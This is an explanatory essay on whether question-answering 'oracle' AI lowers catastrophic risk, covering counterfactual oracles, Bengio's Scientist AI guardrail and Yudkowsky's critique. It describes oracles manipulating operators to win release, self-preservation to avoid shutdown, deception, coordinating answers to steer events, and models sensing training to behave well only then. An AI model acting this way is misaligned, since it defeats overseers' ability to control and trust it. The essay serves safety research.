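# Oracle AI and dangerous information: does an AI that only answers questions lower the risk of catastrophe?

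## What an oracle is, and how an answer could lead to catastrophe

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It does not operate machinery or spend money, so what happens after it answers depends on whoever reads the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate took place. Most writers have in mind a superintelligent oracle, one far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. They worry that such a system might be impossible to stop if it had flawed goals and were free to act. Its makers could perhaps keep much of the benefit by limiting it to answering questions.

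In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Most of the later debate is about the exception for answering questions. They reviewed physical confinement, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, the difficulty of programming a machine to answer and do nothing more, and the psychological weaknesses it might use to influence its operators. According to LessWrong, they concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an unconfined AI. People still disagree about how much safer it is, and against which dangers.

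### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two more active kinds of system, the genie and the sovereign. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a summary for a reading group on the book, defines a genie as a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may lie far in the future. A highway engineer could ask an oracle which part of a bridge is weakest, order a genie to repair that part, or put a sovereign in charge of the region's bridges permanently.

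Bostrom thinks each of these kinds of system could more or less do the work of the others, and that they differ mainly in how people would control them, not in how capable they are. According to Grace, he also remarks that anyone who plans to lock a genie up tightly might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions. This advice assumes that people can build what they want from the blueprints, but a person with bad intentions can build from them too.

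The definition of an oracle doesn't specify how it works inside. An oracle could be an agent (a system that chooses actions to bring about certain outcomes) whose only actions are answers. It could also be a tool, which Bostrom's book describes as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted by a reader in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 16*, 2014).

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the difference between a tool and an agent in a 2012 essay that Grace excerpts. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver into taking that route. He describes both tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given the data *D*. The tool then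 summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent executes *A*. Karnofsky meant this as reassurance, since programmers who can separate the steps can choose to have the program summarise its calculation instead of acting on it. But the same separation means somebody else can later make the program execute *A*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that a powerful question-answering machine could be without goals. In a passage that Grace quotes, he argued that to find the right answer among countless wrong ones, a machine has to plan how it acquires knowledge and decide how to think. The LessWrong entry adds that an oracle might have a reason to seize resources, because more computing power helps any system that aims at correct beliefs. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky calls a powerful optimiser with alien values "a very scary thing", even if it only "wants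 to answer questions". His argument is stronger against a machine that can choose how to learn than against one that merely turns an input into an output, because, as Grace observes, a process can select descriptions for their accuracy and never for their effect on the world.

Oracles also differ in what people ask of them, and a LessWrong entry divides them into predictors, question-answerers and advisors. For the bridge, a predictor would give the probability that a certain joint cracks within ten years, a question-answerer would name the weakest joint, and an advisor would recommend what to do about it. Only the advisor gives a plan, but according to the entry, a question-answerer may be hard to tell from an advisor. An engineer who learns which joint is weakest, for example, already has most of a repair plan.

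### Agency comes in degrees

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take, and therefore its capacity to change the world. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another when all else is equal. A non-agentic system has no such preferences, however capable it is. The paper proposes building one, called Scientist AI.

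The three components don't always occur together. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have no affordances. A chess program has narrow intelligence but prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to predict human text has no preferences about the world, though developers usually introduce some when they train it to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. This claim is about control over the AI itself, and the paper treats what people do with the AI's output as a separate problem.

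An oracle can affect the world more than the locked-in patient can, because it can answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even from inside a perfectly sealed box, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". How much it can do this way depends on how far its readers trust the answers and what they are able to do with them.

A 2026 chatbot that only converses has broad knowledge but few affordances, since it can only output text. That makes it an oracle, but its training has probably made it somewhat goal-directed, so it is not a clear example of an AI without goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which scores seven illustrative systems, places the traditional chatbot below the threshold for agents. Such a chatbot evaluates its replies and refuses harmful requests, but it keeps nothing on which to base those evaluations and does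 not predict what a reply would cause beyond the exchange. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) likewise does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic. However, the plain chatbot is becoming outdated, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* does not apply its classification to current agentic chat assistants. Even if an assistant has the same chat window, it is no longer an oracle once it can take actions such as booking a flight.

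A coding agent has much wider affordances. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that writes and runs scripts, reads the error logs, corrects its mistakes and installs new software packages to gain capabilities it lacks. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), some deployed products also run in the cloud, work to a schedule or start when another program triggers them. These affordances are wide even without a robot body since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the leader of an organisation could do the whole job remotely.

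The coding agent's goal normally comes from a user and lasts for one task, so *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classes it as a "delegated agent". The coding agent also has limited independence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied language-model agents that sent email, executed commands and managed files, and rated their autonomy at level 2 on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). They could carry out sub-tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

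### Four routes from an answer to a disaster

Suppose the highway engineer asks an oracle a routine question: which part of this bridge would bring down the span if it failed? The exchange could end badly in four ways: manipulation, accident, misuse or the conversion of the oracle into an agent.

Manipulation requires an oracle with aims of its own. Such an oracle might exaggerate the danger to the bridge and say that it could give a better answer with a live connection to the region's control systems, which the alarmed engineer then provides. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the worst case, in which the oracle can choose among many outputs, at least one of them leads to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, any intelligent oracle picks the output that frees it. It could feign benevolence, offer bribes, use blackmail or give a series of answers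 whose effects add up.

They offer two designs against this. A counterfactual oracle gets a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden from people and an automatic system later checks it against events. The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for the true expected value. *I* equals 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people read it. The oracle therefore gets no reward for an answer that persuades somebody, and it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer. If the question is how many cracks inspectors will find next spring, the oracle forecasts how many they would find if its forecast prompted no repairs.

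Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, in a setting where published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling. A company that would otherwise earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the public read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast but stayed above zero when people did, because this design trains an oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

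Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its makers consider safe. Neither design was meant to guard against a reader who would use the answer to do harm. If the list names sixteen joints, the oracle's choice conveys only four bits, which is too little to persuade anyone of anything but enough to tell a saboteur which joint to attack.

In the accident, everyone means well and the answer is true. The engineer reinforces the joint that the oracle named, the stiffer joint shifts load onto a neighbouring part that nobody thought to ask about, and the bridge fails two winters later. A better explanation from the oracle would help only up to a point. Grace argues, about a genie that previews its plans, that the future is too large to describe fully in a conversation, so the machine has to summarise and the person may never hear the detail that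 mattered. With a superintelligent oracle, the plan could concern a new industrial process or a change to the climate, and engineers might not get a chance to learn from a failure and try again.

An oracle that works exactly as its makers intended can still be misused. If it tells an engineer which joint in a structure to strengthen, an attacker could use the same answer to decide which joint to cut. Early writers mentioned misuse only briefly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that owners might put oracles to "selfish or destructive" use, then turns to the problem of confinement. Bengio and colleagues are more specific, writing that a user could exploit their own proposed system to design biological weapons, improve explosives or produce tailored propaganda.

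Conversion replaces the human reader with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that repeatedly queries a model and carries out its answers. The oracle supplies the intelligence, the software supplies the ability to act, and whoever wrote the question supplies the goal. For example, a contractor might write a script that asks every minute which part of the bridge is weakest and how to relieve it at the lowest cost, adjusts the traffic signals accordingly, and sends new sensor readings with the next question. If the contractor counted repair bills as a cost but forgot wear on the foundations, the system will wear the foundations down even though every answer is correct.

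Bengio and colleagues warn that users could do this deliberately or inadvertently. Users might also do it to save time. Grace notes that if people are slow and scarce compared with machines, there may be strong pressure to automate every part of a decision.

Misalignment means an AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It causes the manipulation, and it can also arise in a converted oracle with incomplete instructions. Misuse means a user deliberately turns an AI to harmful ends. The accident at the bridge involves neither misalignment nor misuse. An information hazard, a concept Bostrom developed, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, such as the attacker's knowledge of the joint. A manipulative oracle's lie is not an information hazard because it is false.

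An unaligned actor is any person, group, state or AI agent that uses an answer toward ends that would harm humanity. Including AI agents matters because a machine with goals could use the intelligence of an oracle that has none, even if the oracle is perfectly honest.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The debate concerns harms far larger than a collapsed bridge, and these vary greatly in size. A disaster that killed 80 million people would be among the worst in history, but about 99% of people would survive it. To cause human extinction, an attack or accident would have to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, and overcome the efforts of survivors who knew what was happening.

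Writers often cite evidence about smaller catastrophes to support claims about human extinction. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers see more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" from superintelligence, a category that includes extinction and whatever else the respondents had in mind. Similarly, proof that an oracle helps a novice prepare a pathogen would bear on the risk of a deadly epidemic, but it would take a further argument to show that the epidemic could kill everyone.

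That argument is different for each route. Most people who want to do harm also want to live afterwards, which limits what they would attempt. An AI agent that no longer needed human labour would not be limited in this way, and Bengio and colleagues describe why one that aimed to preserve itself might eliminate humanity to avoid being shut down. An accident requires no motive, but to cause a catastrophe it would have to keep spreading after people noticed it.

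There are three positions on the oracle, which differ in how much weight they give these routes. One is that an AI without goals is much safer than an equally intelligent agent, because it has no reason to deceive its users or seize power. Another is that a plan that could cause a catastrophe is dangerous whoever carries it out, so an oracle that supplies such plans offers little protection. The third is that removing the machine's goals removes the threat from the machine, but the danger then comes from its users, and the total risk depends on who they are and what they can do with a correct answer.

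## The case that an AI without goals is much safer

The case goes back to Holden Karnofsky's 2012 essay on "tool AI". A tool such as Google Maps has no goal that is thwarted when a driver ignores the route it displays. Much of what people hope to get from a very intelligent machine is information, such as a forecast or a drug design. If a tool can supply that information, nobody has to build a machine with goals to get it.

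Having goals makes a capable machine dangerous. Suppose engineers tell an agent to keep a region's bridges open. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, and it can do it better with more money and fewer people who can overrule it. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that agents are likely to pursue self-preservation and power in this way whatever their original goal. Stating the goal perfectly would not make the agent safe, because it may learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour during testing. An agent that maximises a reward may also do best by seizing the mechanism that issues the reward and stopping anyone from taking it back. These dangers grow with the agent's intelligence, whereas a machine without goals has no reason to do any of this, however intelligent it is.

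Karnofsky assumed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action. That is harder with a modern language model, because goals can enter during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Developers first train a model to imitate text by people, who want to survive and get their way. According to *AI Safety* (2026), such imitation could explain why some AIs break safety rules to protect other AIs, at a risk to themselves and with no benefit to the user's goal. Developers then reward the answers that human raters like, so training favours answers for their effect on a reader. This may produce a model that flatters its users or, if it is more capable, deceives them.

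Bengio's group wants to train a system that never acquires aims, whereas earlier researchers on oracles mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence that might already have them. In 2025 the group described its proposed system, called Scientist AI, without using equations. It would combine a world model that proposes theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The group hoped it would speed up research, check the actions of AI agents and help people build smarter systems safely.

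The 2026 paper mathematically defines the predictor, the part that answers questions. The predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, uses the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor might return 0.05. The probabilities inside a language model, by contrast, are about which words come next.

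### Recording who said what

Before training, software converts every source text into one of two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. If an inspection firm wrote in a 2024 report that "joint 14 is sound", the record reads "the firm wrote in 2024 that joint 14 is sound". A reading from a strain gauge on the joint becomes a factual record. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion epistemic contextualisation.

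The predictor treats whether joint 14 really is sound as a latent variable, meaning something unobserved whose probability it has to estimate. A second trained model, the explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and these must include the claim itself. To account for the firm's report, the predictor therefore weighs the possibility that the joint is sound against alternatives, such as the firm having skipped the inspection. The authors expect facts to account for most of what the records contain. A single crack can explain an engineer's worried email, a driver's complaint and the gauge reading, whereas a system that only imitated its sources would have to learn each separately.

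Contextualisation should also keep human drives out of the predictor. When a robot in a novel begs its owner not to switch it off, the record states that a character said so. The predictor has to explain why an author would write the line, and training does not reward it for continuing the speech. Likewise, a message telling the system to ignore its instructions is recorded as something somebody wrote. This should give some protection against hostile inputs, but the proposal's safety case does not cover such attacks.

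The 2026 paper sets requirements for the conversion but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The predictor might also learn to treat "x is true" as meaning "people generally say x", because nearly all of its data outside mathematics and formal science are claims. Bengio and colleagues regard the predictor's ability to distinguish the two as an assumption to test, for example by posing the same claim in both forms and comparing the answers.

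### Training toward the posterior

Suppose one joint in ten has a crack, and the gauge gives a high reading on 80% of cracked joints and 10% of sound ones. After a high reading, the probability of a crack is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. This is a Bayesian posterior, the probability after evidence updates a starting estimate, called the prior.

The predictor's target is a posterior for every statement it might receive:

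*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*)

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context, *Dₙ* is the dataset of *n* records, and *P₀* is a broad prior that gives more weight to shorter explanations. The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers are from this target, and it is zero only when the answers match the target on every query. Bengio and colleagues inferred in 2025 that a Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power, which brings it closer to the single best solution. They contrasted this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

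In this argument, an answer is honest if it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on its effects on the world. An honest answer can still be false. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over everything that language can express, so a neural network has to approximate it. The claims about accuracy therefore hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. With enough training, the predictor should rarely give a confident answer that the exact posterior doesn't support.

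### Consequence-invariant training

A predictor that fits past data well could still learn to steer the future if training ever rewarded it for doing so. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the team's World Cup result. He can make his forecast come true by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. A predictor has a similar opportunity if developers publish its forecasts during training and reward the accurate ones.

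Consequence-invariant training removes that opportunity. Developers fix the dataset before training starts, and after that, nothing that results from releasing an answer may affect the objective, the updates or the choice among saved versions of the predictor. If developers later observe what an answer caused, they may add the observation to a larger dataset for a new training run, which treats it as data to explain, like any other record. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one answer to the next. It can still forecast the consequences of an answer without having a goal of bringing them about.

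Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, using symmetry. Suppose heads and tails were swapped in every future coin toss. The original and swapped futures were equally probable, so a training process that doesn't favour any outcome should treat a predictor and its relabelled twin alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and published predictions affect the odds of each step. A consequence-invariant predictor can't drive the marker to +5 from every starting point, because any pull toward +5 on one side has to come with an equal pull toward −5 on the other. But it could drive the marker to zero, which doesn't move when left and right are swapped. The property therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues concede that it would be hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour alone.

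The requirement also constrains the developer. A company that released five versions and kept developing the one whose effects its customers liked most would be selecting for consequences, even if no training run did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a machine has to plan how it acquires knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, can do the searching by looking up documents or running simulations. If a learned component chooses the searches, they say, its only measure of success should be better predictions. This answers Yudkowsky only in part, since a component that learns which searches work is itself pursuing a goal, and they leave the safety of such additions to later work.

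### The guardrail

A predictor with no stake in the outcome would answer a poisoner's question as honestly as a doctor's, so the design does not give users its raw answers. In an example from LawZero, a user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of an event that the designers have marked as harmful, both if the user receives the answer and if the user receives nothing. The predictor puts the chance of harm at 30% if the answer is released, so the scaffold withholds it and returns "noprediction".

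The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds:

excess = logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*Q* is the predictor's estimate and *H* is the harmful event. The scaffold withholds the answer when the excess reaches a threshold, α. LawZero does not give the risk without release, but if it were 1%, a rise to 30% would be an excess of about 3.7.

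Log-odds make the rule sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand would score 6.9, although the probability would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. The rule is less sensitive when the danger is already high. An answer that raised the chance from 50% to 60% would score only 0.4, so it would be allowed if α were set at 1.

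People have to choose *H*. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition will do here, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. They also assume that not answering is safe. That is true for the toxin question, but an engineer who asks whether a bridge will hold tonight may need an answer, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases require a separate analysis.

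The same check can be applied to an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the harm, and the scaffold blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* recommends combining this with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety does not depend on the predictor alone.

### The safety bound

The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm. It fails if the predictor underestimates harm in just those cases where an underestimate lets a disaster go ahead. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

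chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Training loss measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. If developers created a vast number of predictors at random and sorted them by this loss, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a level. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The bound applies at every step of training, so it holds even if developers stop training early.

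The argument that *R* is small applies only to harms that need many errors in the same direction. A randomly flawed predictor overestimates some risks and underestimates others, and most of its errors are unrelated to any particular disaster. In the paper's example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

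The paper presents this number as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor could make all 10,000 errors because of one false belief, such as that a certain kind of reply is soothing when it is harmful. The paper's appendix acknowledges a version of this problem, which is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie along the directions in which predictors with the same loss most easily differ.

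The argument that *C* is small rests on consequence invariance. Since training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, it has no direct way to search for the dangerous ones. It could still favour them by accident if something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data, happened to go together with underestimating harm. The proof assumes that this effect is limited and then takes only a few lines, so the strength of the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

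The case also requires that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the outcome, and that the guardrail would work if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish that the guardrail would work, because many individually acceptable answers could still add up to a disaster. The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't require *C* to be small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its safety approaches that of the ideal guardrail. This result doesn't cover predictors that are still far from the posterior.

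The network might also contain a hidden planner that learned to pursue goals without being rewarded for it. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a planner would either show up in the system's explanations of its answers or have to keep up a pattern of coordinated errors. They say that the training objective penalises such a pattern and that it should be rare. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so the explanations may not reveal everything.

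This case is theoretical. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The 2026 paper suggests trying to refute the case by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it is.

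LawZero's research page describes one experiment on existing language models. Researchers masked parts of the models' internal activity, or added noise to it, during the processing of one sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the same masking during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained, and a deceptive model could use this to behave well only then. The result supports the worry about current models but does not test the predictor. The page omits the 2026 paper, so it may omit other work too. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models.

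### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster without goals can still influence events, because even an honest prediction can change what it predicts. If depositors read a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested having the Scientist AI predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is similar in that its reward depends only on answers that nobody reads. The operators shut it down before they read any of its other answers. This works even for an oracle with goals, provided that it seeks only its reward and can't manipulate the automatic system that scores it.

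The protection limits which questions people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to run the trial even when the oracle's answer stays hidden, because otherwise the scoring system has nothing to check the answer against. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question whenever the first one's answer stays hidden. If they did, the first oracle might predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, so an oracle's answer would again influence the outcome being predicted. The oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, it gets feedback only about once every hundred questions.

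A counterfactual forecast can also be wrong about what happens after people read it, as it was for Armstrong and O'Rourke's invented companies. After publication, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6 was published.

The 2026 design searches for a forecast that stays true after publication. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an event whose effects the predictor can estimate. The scaffold searches for a number *q* that the predictor would still give if people had read *q*. For the company that would have earned 6, the number is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This forecast is correct, but it changes the company's profit by more than the counterfactual forecast does.

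Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate if published. A published 5% chance that a bank will fail might keep depositors calm, while a published 95% chance might start a run, so either forecast could prove accurate. Because accuracy alone can't decide between them, under the proposal the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can audit, such as a rule to prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm. These rules still steer events, but people can see and change them more easily than a preference hidden in a neural network. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

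A rule about harm may not settle which election forecast to publish. Under the 2025 proposal, a guardrail would withhold any prediction that would influence the result. This would protect the election but leave the user without a forecast.

The makers of a low-bandwidth oracle instead limit which answers it can give. They can list the safe answers one by one, or estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous and allow only shorter ones. People do read these answers, so predictions can still be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the best after people have heard it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, such as which share will rise most, because investors rush to buy the one the oracle names.

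Short answers that are safe individually can combine into a dangerous message. Suppose that messages of up to five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but if their operators can't check one half before they receive the other, each oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same across several questions if its reward depended on the later ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that each reward depend on only one answer, and that operators settle the reward before they ask the next question.

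### Could a yes/no oracle steer events?

Some critics think that an oracle with goals could bring about almost anything, even if it could say only yes or no. They point out that any plan can be written as a finite string of ones and zeros. The oracle would answer correctly until its operators trusted it, and then use its answers to spell out the plan one bit at a time. People would carry out the plan without ever seeing it as a whole.

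The operators choose the questions, which weakens this argument. An oracle can dictate a string only if they ask for it one bit at a time. If an engineer asks whether joint 14 will survive the winter, a false "yes" may do harm, but it doesn't give her instructions for building anything, and by spring she will know it was false.

However, an oracle could steer events without dictating a plan. Twenty yes/no answers can be combined in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If a government asked an oracle whether to approve each of twenty projects and followed every answer, the oracle could pick the combination that best served its aims, provided it understood how the projects would interact. It would need aims that extended beyond the current question, and the government would have to trust it on matters that nobody could check in time. If the reward covers only one answer, the oracle has no reason to coordinate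 its answers. Operators can also fix all their questions in advance, so that no answer affects what they ask next.

The critics are therefore right about a yes/no oracle that has lasting aims and whose operators follow its advice without checking it, but not about yes/no oracles in general. This supports removing goals, because even one-bit answers can be dangerous if the system choosing them has a long-term aim.

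Spelling out a plan bit by bit does work when the user wants the plan, even if the oracle has no aims. A user could ask an honest oracle whether the first bit of the shortest program that performs a certain attack is a one, then ask about the next bit, and so on. A one-kilobyte program would take 8,192 questions, which a simple script could send automatically.

### What the safety case leaves out

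Bengio and colleagues limit their guarantee to harm from the predictor's own hidden goals, which excludes errors caused by too little data or computation. The theorem defines danger in terms of the posterior, which may miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The accident with the reinforced joint could therefore still happen. If no record linked stiffer joints to such failures, the predictor might estimate a low risk even without a hidden goal, and the guardrail would let the answer through. The guarantee also does not extend to agents that people build on top of the predictor, or to several predictors that interact.

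It also excludes people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, such as developing the weapons mentioned in the 2025 paper. LawZero accepts that having no hidden agenda does not make a system "a saint". The system can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no preference for following that principle. The guardrail may stop some of these users, depending on whether it can distinguish someone planning a poisoning from a toxicologist. But the guardrail is separate from the predictor, which never withholds an answer by itself. Anyone who ran the predictor without the guardrail could submit the statement about the toxin and receive the 55% estimate.

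## The case that a dangerous plan is dangerous whoever carries it out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and several other writers think a powerful oracle would endanger humanity even if all its users meant well, because they would ask it for plans and then follow them. These writers argue that an oracle has to search a vast space of possible plans to be useful on hard problems, and that the search favours plans that reach the stated goal, whether or not they are harmless. People can't fully check a plan that goes beyond their understanding, but they carry it out anyway because they asked for it only when they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

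Yudkowsky argued much of this case in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), his answer to Karnofsky's proposal to build tools instead of agents. He returned to it in September 2021, in a written exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo. Nate Soares, who moderated, suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky might disagree about whether an AI strong enough to secure the world's future would use its outputs to steer that future, unless its makers did a lot of work to prevent this.

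### Why a search for plans might find dangerous ones

Karnofsky's sketch of a tool assumed that the program could score every possible action before it reported the best one. Yudkowsky replied that no program can go through them all. Even a route planner doesn't check every route, and a faster search method may return a route that is only close to the best. The route the driver gets then depends on the search method as well as the driver's wishes.

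Finding a good solution can be hard even when scoring one is easy. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube. Yet by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He infers that an oracle able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. If a user asked it how to cure cancer, it would return a plan that scores well and that its methods find easily. The user would set the goal but have little control over the kind of plan it returned.

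In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger writes that he expects most plans for superhumanly ambitious projects to be dangerous. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions, including text outputs, that pushes the world toward a hard-to-reach state. He imagines drawing one at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would succeed in some superhumanly ambitious project, such as inventing software that emulates a human brain at high speed. He thinks that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

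Bensinger gives several reasons to place the danger in the task rather than in some special property of agents. A project that hard takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Gathering resources and removing opponents help a plan succeed, just as they help an agent. People can get in the plan's way because they use up air, water and land, and because they might build a rival AI with a different plan. A plan can contain steps against them even if whoever wrote it doesn't hate humans.

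Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a malfunctioning time machine. It has no mind or desires, but it emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, some of its outputs will cause their deaths. Ngo asked about a planner that only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied that if a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the superintelligence sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes the sequence into an email.

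In the thought experiment about the random plan, Bensinger's reasons show that seizing resources can help a plan succeed, but not by how much. Seizing resources also adds steps, which makes a plan less likely to be chosen if the weighting favours short plans. The conclusion that a random plan would probably be dangerous therefore assumes that the gain in success outweighs the penalty for length, or that dangerous plans have many more working variants than harmless ones. This may be true of plans for brain emulation, but Bensinger doesn't demonstrate it.

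Bensinger acknowledges in a footnote that sampling plans at random is a poor approximation of machine learning, but he considers it a better guide than the plans of very clever humans, which share human values and habits of thought. A reader in the discussion under his essay objects that training favours simple models of the world, which is different from favouring short plans. A system that learned simple models from human writing might produce plans much like those of people. Bensinger answers that a system that could use imitation to do things no human can would probably have alien inner workings, since a system can model humans without resembling them.

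### What a reader of the plan can check

If most plans that work are dangerous, safety depends heavily on the people who read them. Yudkowsky doubts that an oracle could explain its plans well enough for them to judge. A chess computer bases its recommendation of a pawn move on a tree of billions of move sequences, which no player could read. An oracle might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and the doctors would have to trust that the protein folds as described. A laboratory could at least make the protein and test it, but nobody can rehearse a plan that changes the whole world and can be carried out only once.

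In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong doubts that people could simply pick the good plan from a tool AI's list. In the hopeful version, they ask the tool to prevent human suffering, it lists "kill everyone" and "cure all diseases", and they pick the cure. Armstrong thinks the list would be far longer and might not include the good options. Each plan would also be harder to recognise, because it would read more like a set of instructions to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and send a certain email to a politician. People would depend on the tool's summary to learn what following the instructions would do.

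Someone therefore has to define what counts as a good summary of a plan. If the test is whether people in the future will agree that the summary was accurate, a plan to lobotomise everyone could pass with the summary "cure all humans", because nobody would object afterwards. Developers can't rely on people to rate the summaries, since the raters don't know what the full plans would do. They could train the tool on toy problems and spot-check some summaries of real plans. Armstrong considers this better than nothing but weak as a security measure.

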